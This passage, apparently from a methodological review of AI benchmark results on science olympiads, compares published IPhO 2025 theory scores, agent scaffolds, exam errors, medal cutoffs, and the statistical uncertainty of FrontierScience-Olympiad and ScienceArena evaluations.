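Jian and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on the IPhO 2025 theory paper, where it scored 26.4 out of 30 with a direct prompt. Three other teams tested the same model on the same paper without a scaffold and got lower scores: 21.4 in *Physics Supernova*, 22.7 from Yu and colleagues in their HiPhO benchmark, and 24.1 from Zhao and colleagues. The four scores differ by up to five marks, more than twice what LOCA added on this exam. Yichen Huang, co-author of the IMO pipeline, reports in *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* that an agent using a newer model earned all 30 marks in each of five runs.

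### Published results for one theory paper

The exam has three ten-mark problems, about galaxies, a clock powered by changes in air pressure, and champagne bubbles. Students found the clock problem hardest. About 5 marks on it were enough for the top 10%, compared with 9 for galaxies and 8 for champagne.

In the table, a dash marks missing information. HiPhO, which omits drawing questions, marks out of 29.4.

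| Model | Scaffold | Attempts | Figure input | Grader | Full mark | Score | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S1 | none | mean of 8 | images | LLM judge | 29.4 | 15.9 | Yu and colleagues |
| Intern-S1 | PhysicsMinions | mean of 3 | descriptions | LLM judge | 29.4 | 20.8 | Yu, Yao and colleagues |
| P1 | none | mean of 8 | none | LLM judge | 29.4 | 21.2 | Chen and colleagues |
| P1-VL | none | mean of 8 | images | LLM judge | 29.4 | 21.0 | *P1-VL* |
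| GPT-5 | none | mean of 8 | images | LLM judge | 29.4 | 22.3 | Yu and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | none | 1 | – | two medallists | 30 | 21.8 | Zhao and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | mean of 5 | images | human experts | 30 | 21.4 | *Physics Supernova* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | mean of 8 | images | LLM judge | 29.4 | 22.7 | Yu and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 1 | – | two medallists | 30 | 24.1 | Zhao and colleagues |
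| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | – | – | – | 30 | 26.4 | Jian and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Physics Supernova | mean of 5 | images, with a reading tool | human experts | 30 | 23.5 | *Physics Supernova* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | SciAgent | – | images, with a reading tool | LLM judge, checked by experts | 30 | 25.0 | Li and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LOCA | – | – | – | 30 | 28.6 | Jian and colleagues |
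| Gemini 3 Pro | none | mean of 8 | images | LLM judge | 29.4 | 25.2 | *P1-VL* |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | undisclosed | – | – | LLM judge | 30 | 26.3 | Google, cited by Huang |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | none | 1 | descriptions | LLM judge | 30 | 29.45 | Zhao and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Huang's agent | each of 5 | cropped images, with code | human | 30 | 30.0 | Huang |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.4 marks higher in Zhao and colleagues' study than in HiPhO, but GPT-5 scored 0.5 marks lower, so stricter grading in one study can't explain all of the differences. Gemini's lead over GPT-5 was 0.4 marks in HiPhO and 2.3 marks in Zhao and colleagues' study.

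The text-only P1 scored slightly higher than P1-VL on this exam, and with PhysicsMinions its lead grew to 23.2 against 22.1. This is odd because *P1-VL* uses a question from the same exam, about measuring champagne bubbles in a picture, to argue that text-only models face an "insurmountable information gap". Huang suspects that the figures were too hard for P1-VL, and that misreading them may have hurt its score.

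### What Physics Supernova's tools added

In Physics Supernova, a manager agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro decides each step as it works instead of following a fixed sequence. It writes a line of reasoning and then a short piece of code that calls a tool, reads the result, and repeats this process until it has answered every question.

Each tool is another call to the same model. An image analyser receives one high-resolution figure and a specific task, such as reading the height of a curve. An answer reviewer checks for wrong expressions and results that make no physical sense. A third tool summarises progress, because the software has no built-in way to do this.

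The team ran the exam five times with the full system, five times without each of the two main tools, and five times with the bare model. Human experts, including former olympiad medallists, marked the scripts against the official marking scheme. The table gives the average marks and the standard deviation of the total.

| Version | Galaxies | Clock | Champagne | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 9.02 | 6.08 | 8.40 | 23.5 ± 0.8 |
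| Without the image analyser | 8.58 | 5.98 | 8.26 | 22.8 ± 0.6 |
| Without the answer reviewer | 8.62 | 5.54 | 8.26 | 22.4 ± 0.6 |
| Bare Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.46 | 5.30 | 7.66 | 21.4 ± 1.1 |

The full gain of 2.1 marks is about 3.5 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Removing the reviewer lowered the score by 1.1 marks, half of them on the clock problem. Removing the image analyser lowered it by 0.7, mostly on the galaxy problem, which needs the most precise measurements. The drop in the total could be due to chance, but scores on the galaxy problem varied so little between runs that the drop there is probably real.

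One of the galaxy questions asks for the positions of three peaks on a graph. The correct answers are 0.03, 0.15 and 0.26 MHz. In all five trials without the image analyser, Gemini put the third peak at 0.28 MHz and the first too high. The analyser cut the average error from 0.015 to 0.004 MHz, although Gemini still misread the first and third peaks by 0.015 MHz in one of the five trials with it.

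The team did not test the manager agent with both tools removed, so the results don't show how much the agent helps by itself. In a separate experiment, the team added WolframAlpha, an online service that computes answers from reference data. They wrote ten questions that depend on such data, for example on the properties of steam at high pressure. With WolframAlpha, the number of answers accurate to three digits rose from three to nine. Physics Supernova did not use WolframAlpha for its olympiad score.

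### How the Gemini agent reached full marks

Huang prepared the exam by hand because automatic text recognition often makes errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro uses a fixed number of tokens for each image, about 2,240 at the resolution Huang chose, so blank margins waste some of them. Huang therefore cropped the figures closely and split those with two panels into separate images. When a question referred to a table on the answer sheet, Huang added the table to the text. Huang did not measure how much any of these steps helped.

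The agent answers one question at a time, with its earlier final answers still in view. On the clock problem, which requires no measurements, it uses seven calls per question:

1. Gemini writes four separate solutions.
2. Two calls each take a pair of solutions, look for errors and write a corrected version.
3. A final call combines the two corrected versions in the same way.

For the other two problems, the agent starts from two solutions instead of four. Another call then checks whether the answer relies on a measurement from a figure. If it does, Gemini measures the figure again in a separate conversation. It can read the value directly or write a Python program that locates the object and counts pixels. The program is usually more accurate, but direct reading works better when a point lies exactly on a grid line. The agent takes three measurements, uses the median to limit the effect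 of an outlier, and rewrites the solution. A question takes about four calls, or about eight if it involves a measurement.

The final answers were perfect in every run, but some first drafts contained errors. In two consecutive questions about the clock, 5 of the 20 drafts had an extra minus sign. The force pushes a mass away from its starting point, and the wrong sign turns it into a force that pulls the mass back, like a spring. Huang guesses that Gemini adds the minus sign because its training data contained so many examples of springs.

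Whenever a correct draft and a wrong one were paired, the combining call chose the right sign. The agent should therefore fail only if all its drafts are wrong. If drafts fail independently a quarter of the time, the chance of getting both questions right is

(1 − 0.25^n)²,

where n is the number of drafts. One draft gives 56%, two give 88% and four give 99%. Huang estimated separately that a two-draft agent would earn full marks on the clock problem about 90% of the time. The bare model could already solve these questions, and the agent made it much more reliable.

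Huang describes the work as a search for the combination of methods that gives a perfect score on this exam. Huang therefore chose the system's design using the same exam it was scored on, as the PhysicsMinions team did, so we can't tell from its five perfect runs how well it would do on another exam.

### Errors in the official exam

Before running the agent, Huang had Gemini 3.1 Pro review the problems and official solutions, then checked its complaints by hand. Three were justified.

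One concerns a graph of orbital speed against distance from the centre of a spherical galaxy. The mass inside a distance r is

M = v²r / G,

where v is the orbital speed and G the gravitational constant. This mass can't shrink as r grows, because a larger sphere contains everything in the smaller one. On the exam's graph, however, v falls so fast that it does shrink. Students had to read one point and calculate the mass, and the official scheme accepts answers within 25% of 9 × 10⁸ solar masses. A student who chose a point close to the peak could read it perfectly and still fall outside that range. Huang left the graph alone but changed the marking, so that any accurately read point beyond the peak earns the 0.1 marks.

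The second error is in the graph with the three peaks. The graph shows the gas's radio signal at a higher frequency, but a diagram in the same problem shows the gas moving away from the Sun, which should lower the frequency. Huang reversed the axis label, the only one of the three corrections that changed the agent's input. The third error is a faulty line of algebra in the official champagne solution, which Huang replaced for marking.

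Huang found no public mention of these errors. But Chandler (2025), in *France hosts 55th International Physics Olympiad*, reported that a US contestant noticed an error in the first theory question, left it unanswered, and received full credit from the organisers. Chandler does not identify the error, so it may or may not be one of those Huang found.

The other teams in the table worked from the exam before Huang published the corrections, or do not mention using them. The corrections would probably have little effect on their scores. The marking change for the galaxy's mass affects only a tenth of a mark, but the effect of correcting the reversed graph is unmeasured because nobody has run a model on both versions.

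### Marking the perfect scripts

A human marked the agent's scripts, which avoids the weaknesses of an LLM judge, but the paper mentions no second marker and no blind marking. Some of Huang's decisions also favoured the agent.

The agent could only write text, so Huang accepted a description of a drawing if a student could reproduce the intended drawing from it. Huang also gave full credit when a solution skipped a minor step that an expert could easily fill in. In a 0.9-mark question about an alternative theory of gravity, the official marking scheme gives 0.2 marks for working out what happens at very small and very large distances. The question doesn't ask for this, and Huang did not deduct the marks when some of the agent's solutions left it out.

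A stricter examiner would have deducted those points, leaving 29.8. That would no longer be a perfect score, but it would still beat the best human theory score of 29.2. The effect of the allowance for skipped steps is harder to quantify.

### Whether the model had seen the problems

Contestants sat the theory paper on 21 July 2025, and Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February 2026. Google gives the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2025, but that may not rule out exposure to the exam.

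Huang considers this too optimistic. A knowledge cutoff usually describes the first stage of training, when a model learns from an enormous collection of text. Companies then train the model further on a smaller set of high-quality reasoning problems, which can be newer than the cutoff. An olympiad exam with worked solutions would suit that stage well, so Huang warns readers to interpret the perfect scores with caution.

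The drafts offer some evidence against simple memorisation. A model that had memorised the official solution would be unlikely to get the sign of the clock force wrong in a quarter of its attempts, though it could still have learned the general approach. The bare model's score of 29.75 on the 2026 exam is better evidence, because that exam took place after the model's release. Full marks on the 2025 exam are therefore believable even without any leak.

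The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro don't have this problem, because Google released the stable version on 17 June 2025, about five weeks before the exam. Huang called Physics Supernova the only evaluation on this exam paper with both human marking and no risk of exposure. Zhao and colleagues' score of 24.1 for the bare model now also meets both conditions.

### Gold at 19.7 or at 23.4

Seven of the seventeen scores in the table, including Gemini 2.5 Pro's 22.7 and Intern-S1's 20.8 with PhysicsMinions, would count as gold by HiPhO's standard but not by *ScienceArena*'s.

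HiPhO sets the gold threshold at 19.7, the lowest theory score of any gold medallist. *ScienceArena* uses 23.4, which Li and colleagues report in their SciAgent paper as the gold medallists' average. HiPhO's thresholds are also lower for silver (12.1 versus 17.0) and bronze (7.2 versus 11.5).

The olympiad awards medals on theory and laboratory work combined, and students can rank quite differently on the two. According to Chandler, the student with the best theory score finished second overall, and the one with the best laboratory score finished eighth. The winner earned 43.2 of the 50 marks, and 37 students won gold.

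*Physics Supernova* provides several other statistics that could serve as a gold line for theory.

| Possible gold line | Theory marks | Gemini 2.5 Pro (22.7) | Intern-S1 with PhysicsMinions (20.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest gold medallist, in *Physics Supernova* | 19.4 | above | above |
| Lowest gold medallist, in HiPhO | 19.7 | above | above |
| 37th-best theory score | 20.8 | above | level |
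| Median gold medallist | 22.8 | below | below |
| Average gold medallist | 23.4 | below | below |

The two values for the lowest gold medallist should be identical but differ by 0.3 marks. This doesn't matter here because no score in the table lies between them. The other figures are consistent. HiPhO's count of 21 gold medallists above 22.7 agrees with a median of 22.8, and the top score is 29.2 in three of the studies.

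For a system that takes only the theory exam, the fairest gold-medal cutoff is the 37th-best theory score, which would have won gold if the olympiad had awarded the same number of gold medals for theory alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores comfortably above this cutoff, and Intern-S1 with its scaffold matches it exactly. SU-01, the small model that used Huang and Yang's loop, reaches it only with the loop.

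HiPhO's line is too low for this purpose. *ScienceArena*'s line is too high to call a gold threshold, because the median gold medallist scored 22.8 and more than half of the students who won gold scored below the line. It is more useful for comparing an AI with a typical gold medallist. Physics Supernova passes even this line, but by only 0.1 marks, and its score has a standard deviation of 0.8 between runs.

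HiPhO's full mark is 0.6 lower than the 30 used for the human scores, which puts its models at a slight disadvantage. Even with all 0.6 marks added, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have scored 23.3, still just below the average gold medallist.

### Which differences have a single cause

The medal disagreement is the easiest difference to explain, because the score is the same and only the medal cutoff differs. The gains within one study are also fairly clear. Physics Supernova's gain of 2.1 marks and LOCA's gain of 2.2 come from adding the scaffold, including its extra computation, since the model, exam and type of grader did not change. PhysicsMinions' gain of 4.9 marks for Intern-S1 is less certain, because its developers used this exam to choose its setting.

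SciAgent's 1.5-mark lead over Physics Supernova may not reflect a difference between their scaffolds. Both systems used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Li and colleagues built parts of SciAgent from existing open-source systems, including Physics Supernova. SciAgent's physics worker has the same main components as Physics Supernova. About half of the lead could also be an addition error. SciAgent's marks for the four parts of the galaxy problem add up to 8.8, but the paper lists 9.6. If the marks for the parts are right, SciAgent's total score is 24.2 instead of 25.0.

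SciAgent's remaining 0.7-mark lead is within the normal variation between Physics Supernova's runs. With the corrected sum, the two systems are within about 0.2 marks of each other on the galaxies and champagne problems. The lead comes from the clock problem, where SciAgent scored 6.9 against Physics Supernova's average of 6.08, and where Physics Supernova's scores varied most. The systems also had different graders, so there is little reason to think SciAgent is the better scaffold.

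The four scores for bare Gemini 2.5 Pro are harder to explain. HiPhO takes the higher of two marks, which raises scores, but it leaves out the drawing questions, which lowers them. Zhao and colleagues' single script scored 2.7 marks above the *Physics Supernova* average, about two and a half standard deviations, so luck alone probably doesn't explain the gap. Both teams used human experts, but they prepared the exam separately and may have prompted the model differently. Having the same people mark all the scripts would separate the effect of the graders from the other differences.

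The Gemini agent, which scored 30 to Physics Supernova's 23.5, used a newer model and a different scaffold. It was also given a corrected graph, was marked more leniently and may have been exposed to the exam. The newer model probably accounts for most of the 6.5-mark difference. Zhao and colleagues measured Gemini 3.1 Pro without an agent at 29.45, and at 27.30 in another comparison, so the agent could have added at most a few marks. Running the model alone several times on Huang's version of the exam, and having the same person mark its answers and the agent's, would give a fairer estimate of the agent's contribution.

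## FrontierScience-Olympiad and the choice of reasoning effort

OpenAI released FrontierScience-Olympiad in December 2025. Unlike the tests built on past exams, it consists of 100 new questions in physics, chemistry and biology. GPT-5.2 scored 67.5% on them at low reasoning effort and 77.1% at its highest setting. That gain of 9.6 points is over three times what the PhysicsMinions scaffold added to P1-VL on the same questions. But most of the published comparisons show differences too small to resolve with only 100 questions.

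### A hundred original questions

Forty-two former olympiad medallists and national coaches, with 108 medals between them, wrote more than 500 questions for FrontierScience-Olympiad (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI published 100 of them and held back the rest to check later whether models have learned the published ones.

According to *P1-VL*, the public set has 50 physics questions, 40 in chemistry and 10 in biology. Biology has the fewest because biology questions with a single checkable answer are harder to write. The question writers' listed medals also come from olympiads in physics, chemistry and astronomy, with none from biology.

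Every question is text only and has a short answer. One physics question describes two bodies orbiting each other at a distance R and asks for a point beyond the larger one where a small third mass would keep the same position relative to both. That point is R(1 + 5α/12) from the centre of mass, where α is the smaller body's share of the total mass. A chemistry question asks for the structures of five compounds in a chain of reactions. A biology question describes experiments with two drugs and asks what mainly controls how a cell splices a gene's RNA.

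At least one other expert reviewed each question, and OpenAI dropped it if the writer and reviewer could not agree. The writers also tried their drafts on OpenAI's internal models and had to change any question that a model answered correctly. Wang and colleagues expect this to make the set somewhat harder for OpenAI's models than for others. No students have taken the test, so it has no medal cutoff.

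### All-or-nothing marking

GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, is given the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and judges whether the two answers are equivalent. It should accept a rearranged formula, another name for the same compound, or a number that agrees after rounding to one decimal place. A model gets no credit if it finds only four of the five structures in the chemistry question, or if it derives a formula correctly but makes a slip in the last line. At the IPhO, a student who made that slip would lose only a fraction of the marks.

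This kind of marking depends on the reference answer being right. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists audit six other short-answer benchmarks. In the three drawn from public sources, the physicists examined questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, and attributed only 4 of 152 failures to the model and the other 148 to the questions, reference answers or graders. One automatic grader gave zero for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6·P/18, which is equal. An LLM judge should recognise that, but it can't correct a wrong reference answer. On the one public-source benchmark whose grader included an LLM judge, 18 of the 22 failures came from defective questions or reference answers.

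The audit did not cover FrontierScience, whose expert reviews should have caught many such errors. But testing the draft questions on models could have let some through. If the reference answer is wrong, a model that solves the question correctly is marked wrong, and the question stays in the set.

### One model name, two places in the ranking

At a higher reasoning effort, the same model writes more, which costs more and takes longer. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) reports that the company ran all the reasoning models at "high" except GPT-5.2, which ran at "xhigh". None of the models could browse the web. Each score is an average over 20 runs.

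| Model | Reasoning effort | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | xhigh | 77.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | high | 76.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | high | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | high | 70.0% |
| GPT-5 | high | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | low | 67.5% |
| Grok 4 | high | 66.2% |
| o3 | high | 62.9% |

The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems* gives 67.5% as GPT-5.2's score at the low reasoning setting. At that setting GPT-5.2 would have come fifth instead of first, behind both of its predecessors, so the model's name alone doesn't identify what OpenAI tested. GPT-5.2's 7.1-point lead over GPT-5.1 also reflects both a newer model and a higher setting.

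Researchers can easily omit the reasoning-effort setting when they copy a score. *P1-VL* lists OpenAI's 77.1% simply as "GPT-5.2", although its own HiPhO results for GPT-5.2 are at "high". Even when the setting is reported, scores from different companies are only roughly comparable, because each company defines "high" for itself. Average token counts would show how much computation each model used.

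More effort did not always help. On FrontierScience-Research, a companion set of 60 open-ended problems at PhD level, GPT-5.2 improved from 18% to 25% with more effort, but OpenAI's o3 did slightly worse at high effort than at medium. Wang and colleagues call the o3 result surprising and, as The Decoder points out, do not explain it. The drop could be due to chance. They ran each question 30 times, which gives 1,800 answers per setting. For scores below 25%, including o3's, the difference between two settings can have a standard error of up to 1.4 points from variation between runs alone.

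### Scores from 2026

In May 2026, Zhang, Su and colleagues reported in *Argus* that their scaffold of the same name scored 80.0% on the Olympiad set, higher than every model they compared it with, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Argus uses a small open-weight Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, which they trained further. Eight agents search the web in parallel, while a "Navigator" records which findings support or contradict each other and starts more searches to fill the gaps.

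The 80.0% is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 77.1%, since OpenAI did not allow browsing. A search can supply an obscure fact about a reagent or a cell line, and it might also turn up the answers, which OpenAI had published five months earlier. Zhang and colleagues took most of their rivals' scores from official reports, so the comparison also mixes results from different harnesses.

ByteDance's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (July 2026) reports scores for smaller models. Gemini 3 Flash scored 73.0% and GPT-5 mini 69.0%, both at high effort, while ByteDance's Seed2.0 Lite and Mini scored 70.0% and 44.0%. Gemini 3 Flash was only about three points behind Gemini 3 Pro, a more expensive model.

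The newest models may have little room left to improve on FrontierScience-Olympiad. After Ansari and colleagues removed faulty questions and corrected the grading, three leading models scored between 85% and 95% on the public-source physics sets. If models score similarly high on FrontierScience-Olympiad, any faulty questions in it would account for a growing share of their remaining errors.

### PhysicsMinions outside physics

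The P1-VL paper used the Olympiad set to test whether its physics model and scaffold also worked in other sciences. For chemistry and biology questions, the scaffold switched to solver prompts and verifiers written for those subjects.

The published percentages all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers if the team ran each question eight times, as it did on HiPhO. The last column gives those counts.

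| Subject | P1-VL alone | With PhysicsMinions | Change in points | Correct answers in eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, 50 questions | 65.5% | 67.3% | +1.8 | 262 → 269 of 400 |
| Chemistry, 40 questions | 71.3% | 77.2% | +5.9 | 228 → 247 of 320 |
| Biology, 10 questions | 30.0% | 26.3% | −3.7 | 24 → 21 of 80 |
| Total | 64.3% | 67.1% | +2.8 | 514 → 537 of 800 |

PhysicsMinions was designed for physics but helped most in chemistry, which supplied 19 of the 23 additional correct answers. The 3.7-point drop in biology comes from three answers and is less than half the value of one question, which is worth 10 points of the biology score. With the older, text-only P1, the scaffold raised the biology score from 22.5% to 30.0%. Together, the two results give little reason to think that PhysicsMinions helps or harms in biology.

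*P1-VL* also credits these results partly to the scaffold's ability to read figures. The questions have no figures, so this ability can't have contributed.

Kimi-K2-Thinking scored 65.1% on FrontierScience-Olympiad, slightly above P1-VL alone, and the two were within half a point of each other in physics. On HiPhO, where it had timeouts, Kimi-K2-Thinking trailed P1-VL by nine marks. The timeouts may explain part of that gap, but many HiPhO questions also require reading images, which Kimi-K2-Thinking can't do.

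### The error from having only 100 questions

Another 100 questions of the same kind would give every model a somewhat different score. If a model answers a share p of N questions correctly in one run, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/N).

For a score of 65% on 100 questions, the standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35/100) = 0.048, or 4.8 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from roughly 56% to 74%. For the ten biology questions, a score of 30% has a standard error of 14.5 points.

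These figures treat each question as simply solved or not. In practice, a model may solve the same question in one run and fail it in the next. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources of variation:

total variance = variance between questions + variance between answers to the same question.

Suppose a model always solves 50 of the 100 questions, never solves 20, and solves the other 30 half the time. Its average is 65%. The variance between questions is 0.1525 and the variance between answers is 0.075, which add up to 0.2275, the same as 0.65 × 0.35. The table shows how the standard error changes with more runs or more questions of the same mix.

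| Test | Answers to grade | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, 1 run | 100 | 4.8 points |
| 100 questions, 20 runs | 2,000 | 4.0 points |
| 100 questions, unlimited runs | unlimited | 3.9 points |
| 200 questions, 1 run | 200 | 3.4 points |

Running the model twenty times on the same 100 questions reduces the error less than adding a second set of questions does, and it costs ten times as much. More runs give a more precise estimate of how the model does on these questions, but they can't show whether the questions happen to suit the model.

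Treating the 2,000 answers as independent questions would wrongly reduce the standard error from 4.0 points to 1.1. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing evaluation results, warns that correct standard errors can be more than three times the ones researchers usually report, because repeated answers to the same question are correlated.

The two kinds of error can differ greatly in size, as they do for Argus. Its scores varied by less than 0.73 points between three runs, and such a small spread suggests that it solves the same questions each time. If so, the standard error for a score of 80% on 100 questions is 4.0 points, which is larger than Argus's 2.9-point lead over GPT-5.2.

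### Comparing two systems question by question

If two systems answer separate sets of 100 questions and both score about 65%, the difference between their scores has a standard error of √(4.8² + 4.8²), or about 6.7 points. When both answer the same questions, some of the luck cancels out, since an unusually easy set raises both scores. For systems A and B, the variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

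The covariance, Cov(A, B), is large when the two systems tend to solve the same questions. A paired comparison accounts for this by subtracting one system's result from the other's on each question before calculating the error.

Suppose A solves 65 questions and B solves 68, in one run each. If 5 questions are solved only by B and 2 only by A, the three-point difference has a standard error of 2.6. If the systems disagree more, with 13 solved only by B and 10 only by A, the standard error is 4.8. Readers therefore can't work out the paired standard error from the totals. They need to know which questions each system got right in each run. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that developers publish the differences between models, the standard errors of those differences and the correlations between scores.

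GPT-5.2 scored 9.6 points higher with more reasoning effort, answering the same 100 questions 20 times at each of two settings. Variation between runs accounts for at most 1.4 points of error in that difference, so more effort clearly helped on these questions. How much it would help on another set is less certain. Without pairing the scores by question, the standard error of the difference is up to 6.3 points, so the size of the gain could still partly reflect luck in which questions were chosen. The results for each question would allow a more precise estimate.

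P1-VL's gain with PhysicsMinions is harder to establish. Even for these 100 questions alone, running each version eight times leaves a standard error of up to 2.4 points, nearly as large as the 2.8-point gain. The scaffold's consistent gains on HiPhO are better evidence that it helps in physics. In chemistry, where it seemed to help most, the only evidence is this set of 40 questions.

Repeated runs are more useful in a paired comparison, because pairing cancels out much of the variation between questions. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison of single runs to be statistically significant. Pairing and averaging over many runs reduce this to 2 to 4 points. Only more questions can reduce the remaining error. OpenAI has over 400 in reserve, and a single run on all 500 would have a standard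 error of about 2.1 points at a score of 65%.

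## ScienceArena and the effects of prompting, retries and graders

FrontierScience-Olympiad marks every answer right or wrong. *ScienceArena*, which Zhao and colleagues released in August 2026, uses real exam papers and gives partial credit under their official marking schemes. It ranks bare models, but they also tested several parts of the harness separately. When they asked for one part of a problem at a time instead of a whole solution, GPT-5.5's score on the IPhO 2025 theory paper rose from 20.80 to 25.63 out of 30. This change needed no verifier, and it added about as much as the PhysicsMinions scaffold added to Intern-S1's score on the same paper.

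### Thirteen exams and fourteen bare models

Seven of the exams are in physics, five in chemistry and one in biology. An LLM judge marks the open-ended answers, and a program marks the biology paper against an answer key. To test the judge, olympiad medallists graded five earlier models' answers to the 2025 IPhO and IChO papers.

Averaged over all thirteen exams, Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 88.7%, followed by two other Gemini models. GPT-5.5 was fifth with 78.8%. But on four exams from 2026 (the IPhO, the IChO, the Nordic-Baltic olympiad and the US physics olympiad), GPT-5.5 came first with 93.3%, almost five points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the other nine, its average works out to about 72%, 16 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro.

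The harness gave models that accept images the original pages on the four 2026 papers, but gave every model written descriptions of the figures on the other nine. This difference can't fully explain the higher scores on the 2026 papers, because DeepSeek V4 Pro received only text throughout and also scored about 15 points higher on those four.

Zhao and colleagues also tested for memorised answers by changing the numbers in some questions. In 69 of 72 trials, the models gave the correct new answer, and they never gave the old one. The models were therefore not repeating memorised final answers, though they could still have learned a method from a published solution.

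### Whole problems or one part at a time

Part-by-part prompting, which Zhao and colleagues call "interleaved", turns the IPhO 2026 paper into 23 requests instead of three.

It scored higher than whole-problem prompting in all 16 comparisons, across four exams. If the format made no difference and the comparisons were independent, that would happen once in 65,536 times. The comparisons aren't fully independent, because the same models and exams appear in several of them, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

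Zhao and colleagues think the format helps because the model can focus on each part. It may also reason for longer in total, because each request has its own allowance of reasoning tokens. Huang and Yang saw the same benefit when they gave a model a second call to improve its first draft.

Research on prompts that combine unrelated questions only partly supports this explanation. *ConPress* (2026) measures how much a model shortens its reasoning on each question when a prompt contains several. But *Batch Prompting Suppresses Overthinking Reasoning Under Constraint* (2025) found that two reasoning models kept their accuracy, or slightly improved it, while using fewer reasoning tokens per question. A token limit may not be the main obstacle either, since raising it from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens made almost no difference in *REST* (2025), which gave 34 models several problems at once. These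 results may not carry over to olympiad problems, whose parts depend on each other and need longer derivations. Running both formats with the same total number of tokens would show how much of the gain comes from extra reasoning.

Prompting a model one part at a time does not correct a solution that starts from the wrong physics. On the IPhO 2025 clock problem, GPT-5 missed that the total force is conserved and scored zero on two consecutive one-mark questions. Its equations were detailed but described the wrong situation, and it based each later part on that mistake.

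### Retrying a failed answer or scoring it zero

Zhao and colleagues' rule of resending a request up to five times when the answer is unusable can matter as much as the prompt. Suppose that each attempt fails to produce a usable answer with probability f, and that usable answers earn a share q of the marks on average. If the first failure counts as zero, the expected score is

(1 − f) × q.

With up to five retries and independent failures, it is

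(1 − f⁶) × q.

If f is 10% and q is 80%, the model scores 72% under the first rule and almost exactly 80% under the second. The retries add only about 11% to the number of calls. In practice the difference in scores is probably smaller, because a model that runs out of tokens on a hard question is likely to do so again.

Zhao and colleagues retry answers that break off halfway, which are clearly incomplete, but they also retry answers that contain nothing concrete. The second kind of retry is closer to using a verifier, since somebody or something has to judge the content.

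Other evaluators use stricter rules. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) counts failures, timeouts and exhausted budgets as unsolved. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of legal documents, gives no credit to responses that use all 32,768 tokens without reaching an answer. It treats a retry policy as a separate configuration and says researchers should report its cost separately. *What Broke & Why* (2026), however, argues that such zeros measure the token budget rather than the model's ability, and recommends rerunning the test with a larger budget if many answers were cut off.

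Under its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis retries up to 30 times when the connection to a model fails, but generally scores the first answer it receives. This middle course is easier to defend than either extreme, because a dropped connection doesn't reflect a model's ability, while exceeding a generous output limit partly does.

The measured effects of retries and scaffolds are large enough to change a ranking. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026), a retry raised one model's accuracy from 74% to 77%. *GVS5H* (2026), which describes a programming scaffold, shows how missing answers can exaggerate a scaffold's benefit. Qwen3.8-27B solved 66.8% of the tasks with a single call and 92.4% with the scaffold. In 35 of the 500 single-call runs, the model produced no code, and the scaffold solved 28 of those tasks. Those 28 tasks account for 5.6 points of the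 25.6-point gain, and simple retries might have recovered some of them.

Zhao and colleagues apply their rule to all fourteen models, so it doesn't obviously favour any one of them. But the resulting scores can't be compared with results that include unfinished attempts, such as those for Kimi-K2-Thinking in *P1-VL*.

### The judge compared with medallists

The medallists marked ten scripts, five for each exam, whereas the HiPhO team compared its judge with a human expert on two scripts. Zhao and colleagues tested two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Both gave total scores within one point of the medallists' totals, but agreed with the medallists less closely on single questions.

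| Judge | Exam | Average error, as a share of the question's marks | Correlation with medallists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | IPhO 2025 | 9.2% | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | IChO 2025 | 7.5% | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | IPhO 2025 | 9.7% | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | IChO 2025 | 13.8% | 0.87 |

As with HiPhO's judge, generous and harsh errors cancel in the totals. On the physics paper, Gemini 3.5 Flash was off by an average of 0.07 marks per item across 40 items. If all those errors had been in the same direction, a script's total would have been wrong by 2.8 marks.

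Even a one-point grading error can decide a medal, and one point less on each paper would have put Gemini 2.5 Pro below the gold line in both chemistry and physics. The medallists gave it 36.71 out of 60 on the chemistry paper, where Zhao and colleagues put the gold line at 36.6, and 24.1 on the physics paper, where they put it at 23.4.

Zhao and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash to grade all the open-ended 2026 exams, although it was the less accurate judge in chemistry. The medallists did not grade those exams or any of the national and regional ones, so the calibration covers only two of the twelve exams that need a judge. It also covers only bare models from 2025, and newer models make fewer obvious mistakes.

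### Six judges for one set of answers

In another experiment, six models marked Gemini 3.5 Flash's answers to the 2026 IPhO and IChO papers. Each model marked the same answers three times. Four models saw the official pages as images, and two worked from text. The table gives the average totals.

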